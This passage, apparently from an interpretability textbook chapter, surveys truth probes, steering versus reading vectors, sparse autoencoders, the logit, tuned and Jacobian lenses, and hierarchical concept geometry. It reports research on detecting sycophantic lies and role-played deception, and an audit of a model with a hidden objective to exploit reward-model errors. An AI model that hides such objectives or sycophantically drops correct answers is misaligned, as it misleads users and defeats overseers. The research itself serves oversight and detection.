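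*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why such a line would form. In the paper's training data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so a model can predict the next token better if it can tell which kind of text it is reading. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a line.

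### What the word "not" does

Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in France". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions:

activation ≈ topic average + τg + τpq

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The vector q points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

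The product τp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences if they name Japan instead. So q represents whether the claim would be true without any "not". Marks and Tegmark had suggested a feature of this kind that responds to closely associated terms, such as "Beijing" and "China".

The formula also shows when a probe will fail. In affirmative statements the step from false to true is 2(g + q), and in negated ones it is 2(g − q). A researcher who subtracts averages using affirmative statements alone gets the direction g + q. How well it separates negated statements depends on

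(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

If g is longer than q, the direction still ranks true negated statements above false ones. If g and q are equally long, it can't separate the two at all, and if q is longer, it ranks the false statements above the true ones.

Bürger and colleagues fitted g and q to layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, using statements on six topics. They measured how well readings along g separated true statements from false ones by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For affirmative and negated statements together, g scored 0.98. After they averaged the activations within each topic, two directions explained more than 60% of the variance, compared with only about 10% in the raw activations. Adding German sentences or sentences joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal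 a significant third direction. A classifier built on g also identified lies in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. It classified about 94% of the clear-cut answers correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

The second dimension may be important only in some layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions. At layer 7, q explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and g about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and in later layers g explained more than q. Marks and Tegmark had earlier found the same sequence in Llama 2 13B, where the steps for affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular,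 then aligned. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane found at layer 12 is a stage in the computation and not a general property of how models represent truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also reports differences between models, with more capable ones representing truth more consistently under negation.

### A vector to add and a vector to read with

Researchers use "the truth direction" for both the displacement v and the weights w of a probe. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but researchers add v to an activation h, whereas they use w to compute a reading from the activation, w · h.

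A small example shows how they can differ. Suppose activations have two numbers and depend on whether a statement is true (t = 1 or 0) and whether it mentions a capital city (f = 1 or 0). Truth adds v = (1, 0), and mentioning a capital adds u = (1, 1). The activation is then

h = tv + fu = (t + f, f)

Using v as a probe gives t + f, so a false statement about a capital gets the same reading as a true statement about another town. The probe w = (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from v, gives (t + f) − f = t, which is correct in every case. But w is the wrong vector to use as a displacement, because w = 2v − u. Adding it to an activation raises truth by two units and lowers the capital-city feature by one.

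Marks and Tegmark use a similar case to explain why logistic regression, which finds the best vector to read with, can classify well but steer badly. They also give a formula, w = Σ⁻¹v, that converts the steering vector v into the reading vector w, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. If half the statements in the example mention a capital and each number also has independent noise with variance 0.01, the formula gives a vector proportional to (1.04, −1), close to the ideal probe.

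Now describe the same activations in new coordinates by multiplying each one by

A = [1 −1; 0 1]

with the semicolon separating the rows. The activation becomes (t, f). The displacement becomes Av, like any other difference between activations. The probe has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w, because only then does it give the same readings as before.

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
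|---|---|---|
| Activation | (t + f, f) | (t, f) |
| Displacement v | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Probe w | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Reading w · h | t | t |
| Angle between v and w | 45° | 0° |
| Distance from a false statement with a capital to a true one without | 1 | 1.41 |
| Distance from a false statement with a capital to a false one without | 1.41 | 1 |

As with rotated word embeddings, the next layer's weights can undo the change, so the output stays the same, but the change removes the angle between the two truth directions. A false statement about a capital was originally closer to a true statement about another town than to a false one about that town, but in the new coordinates it is closer to the false one.

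In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the usual evidence for the linear representation hypothesis includes cosines, lengths and distances, which need a metric (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) that the hypothesis doesn't supply. The hypothesis can mean that a concept is a constant displacement, that a probe can read it, or that activations are sums of feature vectors. All three claims stay true under any invertible change of coordinates. Cosines between displacements stay the same only under rotation, reflection or uniform rescaling, and rescaling changes distances, but every invertible change preserves the dimension of a subspace. Yao and colleagues want researchers to specify which representations they count as equivalent, because a property that differs between equivalent representations can't support a claim about all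 of them.

An attention head compares a query vector and a key vector by their dot product. In standard attention, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose changes no output, but it can change the cosine between two keys to almost any value. What the model computes therefore doesn't determine that cosine. Researchers usually measure truth directions in the residual stream, which this transformation doesn't affect. Yao and colleagues accept that angles there are facts about one trained network, but they object to generalising from those angles before anyone has checked that they are stable across training runs.

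Another response is to choose a metric deliberately. Lee and colleagues describe work by Park and colleagues, who defined an inner product (a generalised dot product) under which the displacement and the probe for a concept correspond. Concepts that can vary independently were perpendicular under this inner product. Golechha and colleagues replied that random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so perpendicularity is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

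### How far a truth direction carries

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But they did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer for the one a user prefers. They also failed when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, so a general direction existed, although training on the narrower datasets had not revealed it.

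Ying and colleagues then tried to predict which probes would transfer. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variance in transfer scores. A version weighted by the covariance Σ of the test activations explained 98%:

w₁ · Σw₂ / √((w₁ · Σw₁)(w₂ · Σw₂))

This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. It stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates, because the metric comes from the data. Because the quantity is a correlation, the near-perfect prediction is also less surprising. If one probe classifies a dataset almost perfectly, another probe whose readings correlate closely with it should do well too.

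Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to move sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods. Probes trained on factual and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

Probes can fail to transfer even within a single subject. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained part of the information, but along another direction. Probes also performed poorly on multi-step arithmetic. The harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, probes trained with this prompt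 were almost perpendicular to the original ones in some layers, and the original probes sometimes lost much of their accuracy.

A direction that can be used to read truth in many settings may still be poor for steering. Ying and colleagues removed the general directions from the activations of Llama 8B and then found directions specific to one kind of truth. They added directions of both types while the model processed 1,024 factual questions, and compared the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. The specific directions widened the gap in favour of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, and the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These effects were small and mostly changed the model's confidence, not its preferred answer. The general direction also reflected data on sycophancy, which the factual questions did not test. All these directions came from probes, so the experiment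 steered the model with vectors meant for reading. The general direction might have done better if it had first been converted to a displacement.

### Doing the same with dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder keeps the two objects apart from the start: each feature has one vector for reading and a dictionary vector to add. Its label, however, normally comes from texts in which the feature is active, so the label describes the reading. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows why this says little about steering. The effect of a small edit Δ on an output F is approximately

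average of Δ · ∇F

where ∇F, the gradient, measures how sensitive the output is to each number in the activation. The gradient depends on the later layers, and a score for how well a feature detects a concept doesn't measure it. In the experiments, almost all of the typical steering edit also lay outside the span of the observed activations, where results from ordinary inputs are a poor guide.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues measured the effects of features directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026). They used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each context in which a feature was active, they rebuilt the activation with and without that feature and recorded the change in the model's scores for every word in its vocabulary. Removing a feature always moves the activation along the same line, but the later layers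 can turn that movement into a different change in output in each context.

One group of features helped control which country the model assigned to a city. Only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data changed the output in one consistent direction. Some kind of low-dimensional pattern was more common, appearing in 14% of features in the ReLU SAE, 36% in the TopK SAE and 30% in a variant of the BatchTopK SAE.

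Another group of features was active when the model copied words or followed rules given in the prompt. These features affected the model's accuracy. In one task, the model had to find a pair of trigger words in a list and output the matching label. Removing nine TopK features cut its accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at about 94%. Yet across all the tasks and SAEs, only 3 of 239 selected features affected the output in a consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues point out that copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise the scores of different words, so a feature can serve the same function each time but change the output in different ways.

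Part of this variation may have little to do with SAEs. A truth direction found by subtracting averages passes through the same kind of later layers, and Hoang and colleagues did not run their test on such directions. Marks and Tegmark's test also suited a single displacement unusually well, because the answer was always TRUE or FALSE.

SAEs have often done poorly in direct comparisons. According to Hoang and colleagues' summary of the literature, Wu and colleagues (2025) used their AxBench benchmark to show that SAE features were unreliable for steering and often worse than simpler methods. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs whose encoders or decoders were frozen at random values did about as well as fully trained ones at editing model behaviour and at sparse probing, which reads a concept from a few features. Good scores on these tasks may therefore not show that an SAE has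 found the model's own concepts.

Defenders reply that the problem may be how researchers choose features, more than the features themselves. Arad and colleagues (2025) separate features that mainly capture patterns in the input from those that have an understandable effect on the output, and argue that steering depends on picking the right type. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replaces the usual labels with ones chosen by a different method. With the new labels, SAE steering matched an AxBench baseline that uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. The paper concludes that SAEs can partly fulfil their early promise but do not solve every problem.

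The case for using SAEs is stronger when researchers don't know in advance which concept to look for, because subtracting averages requires labelled examples of both values of a concept. Researchers can use an SAE to find concepts to investigate, as Anthropic did in its audit of a model with a hidden objective. Benchmarks built on known concepts don't measure this benefit. Once researchers have found a concept this way, they can collect examples with and without it, subtract the averages and test whether the resulting displacement steers the model better than the SAE feature.

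## Reading activations as words

SAE features come without labels, but a language model already contains a large set of labelled directions, which it uses to turn its last activation into a word. Researchers can use the same directions to read earlier activations.

### From the last activation to a word

The unembedding matrix W, at the end of a language model, has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model rescales its last activation h to a standard size, takes the dot product with each row to get a score (a logit) for each token, and converts the scores into probabilities. The conversion, called softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

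probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the vocabulary has three words: "spider" with the row (1, 0), "ant" with (0, 1) and "tax" with (−1, 0). If we leave out the rescaling, an activation of (2, 1) gives scores of 2, 1 and −2, and probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%.

The logit lens applies this calculation to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. It can work because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so activations in late layers already resemble those in the final layer.

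Activations in early layers resemble it much less. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even readings that look sensible are hard to interpret, because the same feature can take different forms in different layers. In the example, an earlier layer might store the two numbers in the opposite order, and later layers might swap them. The earlier layer's activation for "spider" would then be (1, 2), and the logit lens would put "ant" first.

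The paper's remedy is the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction at each layer. With the language model held fixed, training fits a matrix A and an offset b to bring softmax(W · norm(Ah + b)) as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In the example, A would swap the two numbers back. In the paper's tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens.

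However, the tuned lens can predict the final answer well without describing the current activation well. If early activations make the answer "red" likely, training rewards the lens for predicting "red" from them, even if the model is still computing which planet the question is about.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned correction with one based on measuring how a small change to an activation would change the model's later output. For one prompt, the Jacobian matrix describes these effects. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final activation changes as one number in the earlier activation changes.

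A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a general tendency to make the model say a word with the particular use that this prompt makes of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each:

J = average of ∂(final activation at position t′) / ∂(activation at position t), for all t′ ≥ t

The average includes later positions, so the method can find words that the model might say several tokens from now. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then gives word scores in the usual way:

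softmax(W · norm(Jh))

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. In the example with swapped numbers, J swaps them back, so the J-lens correctly ranks "spider" first. Each row of WJ is the J-lens vector for one token, a direction in the earlier layer's activation space.

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, and numbered its layers from 0 to 100. They compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that required the model to compute a known concept without saying it. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two. On one prompt, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, and the tuned lens gave "red"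 from layer 38 onward.

| Lens | Correction before the word scores | Source of the correction | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | None needed | Noise in early and some middle layers |
| Tuned lens | Ah + b | Training to match the final prediction | Skips ahead to the answer |
| J-lens | Jh | Average effect of small changes | Noise in roughly the first third of the layers |

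### A dictionary made of vocabulary words

The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors can usually rebuild any activation exactly, in many different ways. Such a translation would not be very informative. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few words at a time, typically no more than 25, each with a strength of zero or more. The J-space is the set of all points these sums can reach. Sums of two J-lens vectors fill the wedge between them, and the J-space is the union of a vast number of such wedges, each with up to 25 edges.

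For a given activation, a search procedure looks for the few word vectors and strengths whose weighted sum comes closest to it. That sum is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

The result resembles an SAE's output, but the dictionary is already labeled, so nobody has to infer the labels from examples. Each label is the word that its vector tends to make the model output, rather than a summary of the inputs. The label therefore gives some evidence about how the model uses the vector, though only about the average effect of small changes.

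Ready-made labels are convenient for auditing. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model from Anthropic's earlier audit whose hidden objective is to exploit errors in reward models. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when it was asked for a banana bread recipe. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective, or when the researchers applied the logit lens to the model with the objective. However, the researchers knew which words to count, and a real auditor would not. They also warn that the top words sometimes make no sense to a reader.

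The J-space component is a small part of the activation. In the middle layers, about 25 words were typically active at once. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance, after the researchers subtracted what the same number of random directions could explain.

### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the strengths of two words inside an activation. If c₁ and c₂ are the activation's coordinates along the J-lens vectors v₁ and v₂, the new activation is

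h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

This swap moves the activation in a straight line from one word towards the other and leaves everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. For example, Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became "6", although neither animal appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, swaps like this produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

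These results could also occur if the vector for "ant" happened to contain some of the vector for "6". The researchers therefore also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computed the answer from the intermediate concept.

They also tested whether the small J-space component mattered more than the large remainder. To get a vector for each intermediate concept, they averaged activations from prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts, much as Marks and Tegmark had done for truth. Only about 10–15% of the vector's variance lay in the J-space.

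| Part of the concept vector swapped | Share of 90 prompts with the intended answer |
|---|---|
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder worked mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. Variance is therefore a poor guide to which part of an activation affects the answer. Because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, its vectors should be good at changing that output. The legs example is more informative than a test in which the model only names the swapped concept, because later layers had to use the concept to compute a new answer.

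### What lies outside the J-space

A model can represent the same information inside and outside the J-space and use the two for different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the tokens of the question that followed. The model answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and still detected when a French sentence interrupted it.

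Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position gave a similar division. The researchers kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, so that they would not just block the answer. Even when they removed vectors across many layers, scores barely changed for multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text. Scores fell sharply for translation, summarisation and questions with several steps. They fell less for arithmetic word problems when the model could write out its working.

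Gurnee and colleagues describe what lies outside the J-space as mostly automatic processing and bookkeeping. After they excluded features that simply predict the next token, at most about 15% of SAE features lined up closely with a few J-lens vectors. Features outside the J-space included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for the variable in a loop that counts down. The top words for these features were unrelated to what the features appeared to represent. More familiar concepts can also be missing. A sentence in the past tense moved a probe for tense by six standard deviations, but "past" remained far down the word list.

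Some concepts are missing because they have no single token. "Blackmail" appeared only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a second set of vectors from passages that stop just before a given word. They averaged the activations at the end of those passages, subtracted the overall average, and used essentially Marks and Tegmark's formula to turn the result into a vector for reading activations. With these vectors, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave for the composer from Russian to German. The method needs a list of words in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

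A list of words also leaves out distances. When the model had to silently count the characters in a 40-character line, the J-lens gave "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The list shows the candidate values, but not whether they lie on a line or a curve, or how far apart they are. Most of the variance in activations lies outside the part the lens reads, so two activations can have the same top words and still be far apart.

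Swapping countries changed the answers to questions about capitals, languages and continents in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words never worked at normal strength. Gurnee and colleagues say the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for numbers may not match the J-lens vectors for the number words. We can't tell from the word scores alone which explanation is right.

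### Is it a workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that a person becomes conscious of information when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates this with the difference between deliberately planning a shopping trip and adjusting one's posture without noticing. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the J-space has similar functions, such as supporting report and flexible reasoning. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

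In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited from outside experts, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) praise the work but question parts of the comparison. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, wanted evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then blended the input embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activation changed gradually with the blend, but from around layer 38 it switched sharply from one country to the other. The part of the activation outside the J-space also switched sharply, though somewhat later, so the effect isn't unique to the J-space.

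Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active concepts was a lot, since estimates of human working memory are usually three or four items. Further tests showed that the number of words overstates the number of ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at once across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the J-space after it had read the first few. The J-lens apparently translated the single idea "animals" into dozens of words.

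Patrick Butlin and three colleagues raise a problem with applying the idea of broadcasting to language models. In the traditional theory, the workspace sends information to distinct modules, but a language model may have only many circuits that overlap to varying degrees. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge having no evidence of separate modules. They did find that later layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, which shows broad influence but not broadcasting in the traditional sense.

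Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, sets aside the comparison with consciousness but is convinced that models have a shared working memory. He reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B. He also considered another explanation for the swaps. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general direction for "Frenchness" with one for "capital city", without representing France as an intermediate step. The earlier effect of intermediate swaps in Claude counts against this, but on some Qwen prompts swapping the country and swapping the capital worked about equally well. Nanda regards the J-lens as a noisy approximation that will miss some concepts and report others wrongly, and he expects it to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses.

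### Descriptions in sentences

A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't specify how the three are related. Several groups have therefore trained language models to describe activations in English sentences, which can specify such relationships. *Activation Oracles* (2025) adds activations from one model to placeholder tokens in another model's prompt and trains the second model to answer questions about those activations. The training questions have known answers, such as which words came before or after the activation in the original text.

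Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations without needing questions. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. An NLA therefore works like an SAE with English in place of feature strengths. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models first learn from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. Training was unstable without this step.

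Reconstruction is scored by the share of the activation's variance that the rebuilt version explains, but a high score does not mean that the description is true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that NLA descriptions contain false claims about the input text, and that these do not become rarer with training. Gurnee and colleagues point to a possible cause. The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so the reconstructor can learn to use an invented detail as a code word.

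*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another check against invented answers, which samples several answers to the same question and keeps one only if enough of the others match it. This reduces hallucinations, although an error that the oracle makes consistently would still pass. Having the oracle rate its own confidence works less well, because the ratings are usually too high.

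Gurnee and colleagues instead train the reconstructor first and then freeze it, so it can't adapt to made-up content in the other model's descriptions. Their version describes an activation in short phrases, each of which adds a fixed vector to the reconstruction. In Haiku 4.5, the reconstructions explained 31% of the variance after rescaling to give all directions equal weight. The researchers suspect this method produces less made-up content than an NLA, but did not measure this.

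They also compared words from the J-lens with sentences from an NLA by giving each to an automated auditor. The auditor assessed 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. It did about as well with the J-lens as with the NLA on four transcripts and clearly worse on two. In one of those two, the model had answered an English message in Russian. The NLA descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as Russian from the start, but the J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian until the word "vodka". The test's correct answers came from the earlier NLA study, so the J-lens may have missed something or the NLA may have invented it.

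## Categories within categories: a tree of concepts

Many concepts form trees. For example, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. If a model has a vector for each of these, the vectors should be related, because any word for a mammal is also a word for an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) worked out what relation to expect and looked for it in Google's Gemma-2B.

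### An inner product from the output matrix

As with an attention head's queries and keys, a change of coordinates can alter the angles between the rows of the unembedding matrix without changing any token's score. Park and colleagues therefore have to choose how to measure angles. They want an inner product that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it describes. This is called a causal inner product.

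They estimate it from the unembedding matrix. They subtract the average row from every row, compute the covariance matrix of the rows, and multiply each row by the inverse square root of that matrix:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − average of γ)

Here γ(y) is the original row for token y. This operation, called whitening, gives the rows the same spread in every direction. For example, if the rows had a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and ½ along another, whitening would halve the first coordinate and double the second. The causal inner product of two tokens is then the ordinary dot product of their whitened rows.

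### Right angles and simplices

Adding the animal vector to an activation should make all animal words more likely without changing their probabilities relative to each other. A vector that favoured mammals over birds would be partly a mammal vector. Adding a vector v raises the score of token y by v · g(y), so every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector. The dot product should be zero for all other words.

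Three categories are enough to show the resulting geometry. Suppose that after whitening, the vectors are

mammal = (3, 0, 0), bird = (0, 3, 0), fish = (0, 0, 3), animal = (1, 1, 1)

Suppose also that each animal word has the same vector as its category, and that all other words have zeros in these three coordinates. Adding the animal vector raises the score of "dog" by (1, 1, 1) · (3, 0, 0) = 3, and it raises "eagle" and "trout" by 3 as well. The step from animal down to mammal is (2, −1, −1), and

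(1, 1, 1) · (2, −1, −1) = 0

so the parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. It is also perpendicular to the step from mammal to bird, (−3, 3, 0). Adding that step raises the score of birds by 9, lowers that of mammals by 9 and leaves fish unchanged.

The vectors for mammals, birds and fish sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Four categories would form a tetrahedron, and k categories form a simplex, a shape with k corners that spans k − 1 dimensions. An arrangement with fewer dimensions would restrict the model's output. If the bird vector lay halfway between those for mammals and fish, the score for birds would always be the average of the other two, so birds could never be the most likely category. Dogs, cats and elephants would form another simplex, perpendicular to the mammal vector, and the same pattern would repeat further down the tree.

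### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues took their trees from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories and subcategories. They used the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words, looking for a direction that separates these words from the rest of the vocabulary and gives them all similar scores. They scaled the scores so that words in the category should score 1 and all other words 0. In the noun categories, the held-out 30% of words scored close to 1 on average, and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0, so the fitting procedure alone can't explain the result.

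They then added the vector for a contrast between two parent categories to the model's last activation. They measured how this changed the log-odds between pairs of words, first from the two parents and then from two subordinate categories.

| Contrast added | Change for words from the parents | Subordinate contrast | Change for words from the subordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
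| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The average change for the subordinate pairs is near zero, as predicted, but the standard deviations show that the odds for individual pairs often shift by a factor of about three in either direction.

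This is a weaker test than steering in an earlier layer, because the vector enters just before the output and no later layer has to use the concept. The change is a dot product of fixed vectors, so it is the same for every context.

Finally, Park and colleagues measured the angle between each parent's vector and the step to its child. Its cosine was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, and results on Llama 3 8B were similar.

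### Would nonsense categories do the same?

The right angles may say little about meaning. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that whitening pushes token vectors towards being perpendicular whatever the tokens mean. The post imagines a vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions, where whitening can make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. It declares a, b and c to be "bleggs", and divides the bleggs into a "lant", a "nant" and a "blip". If the blegg vector is the average of its three members, these made-up categories have the same geometry as the animals in the example above: (3, 0, 0) can stand for "lant" as well as for "mammal". (The post uses the sum of the members instead of the average, in which case the parent is no longer perpendicular to the step down, though its other two relations still hold.)

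Real vocabularies are much larger than the number of dimensions, so whitening can't make all tokens exactly perpendicular. But random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√2048, or about 0.02. The post reports that categories filled with unrelated objects, and even unembedding matrices with random values, gave plots like those for animals. Words for joy were also roughly perpendicular to the vector for sadness, rather than opposite to it. Simplices are no more surprising, because a few random points in a space this large almost always form one.

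Park and colleagues had tried to rule out chance by replacing each parent with a random category r. The cosine was then far from zero. Lee and colleagues object that this had to happen. If the child c and the random category r are unrelated, then c · r ≈ 0 and

(c − r) · r ≈ −|r|²

which is negative for any r. With vectors of equal length, the cosine would be about −0.71.

In a more informative control, Park and colleagues shuffled the token vectors but estimated parent and child from all their words. The right angles remained, simply because every mammal word is also an animal word. The team then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words. The real vectors still gave right angles, but the shuffled ones gave cosines of around −0.2, much further from zero than chance would produce in a space of this size. The result therefore depends partly on the categories, and so does the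 similarity between siblings. In Gemma, categories that share a parent, such as mammals and birds, tend to have similar vectors, but after shuffling these vectors are almost perpendicular, as they are in the three-category example.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of structure that doesn't require exact right angles. Words that are close together in WordNet's tree tend to occur near each other in text, and this tendency falls roughly exponentially with distance in the tree. Word embeddings such as word2vec depend on these co-occurrence statistics. Nava and Wyart prove that if co-occurrence depends only on tree distance and decreases with it, the main directions of the embeddings separate large branches before small ones.

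One of their examples is a tree with seven words: "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, then "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". Their fitted curve gives a normalised co-occurrence of 1.967 · e^(−1.235d) for two words d steps apart. One can calculate from this curve how much the embeddings spread along each direction. The largest spread, about 3.5, is along a direction on which all seven words have the same sign. The spread is 2.7 along the direction that separates plants from animals, and 1.8 along each of the directions that separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Nava and Wyart found the same order in word2vec embeddings and in the unembedding matrix of Gemma 2B. A model could therefore learn a tree of concepts from pairwise word statistics, without any mechanism specifically for hierarchy.

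All these results concern vectors for single tokens at the end of the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle a relation such as "Babe Ruth is a baseball player", because the names have several tokens. It proposes another way to study hierarchies in intermediate layers. Park and colleagues call the geometry of those layers an open question.

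### Why a general feature goes silent

SAEs work on intermediate layers, where researchers hope to find features for "animal", "mammal" and "dog". Park and colleagues warn that such features may be hard to separate because their vectors point in similar directions. They suggest describing a mammal by the animal vector plus the step from animal to mammal.

An SAE's sparsity penalty discourages this decomposition. In the three-category example, the activation (3, 0, 0) is the sum of (1, 1, 1) and (2, −1, −1). With dictionary vectors of length 1, this sum requires strengths of 1.73 and 2.45, a total of 4.18. A single mammal vector reconstructs the same activation at strength 3. This lowers the sparsity penalty and uses one feature instead of two, but it leaves the animal feature inactive on mammals.

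*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found this behaviour in real SAEs and named it absorption. The paper studied spelling, where the correct answer is always known. Every "short" is also a word that starts with S, so "short" and "starts with S" form a small hierarchy. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one feature seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe classified it correctly. A feature for the word "short" was active instead.

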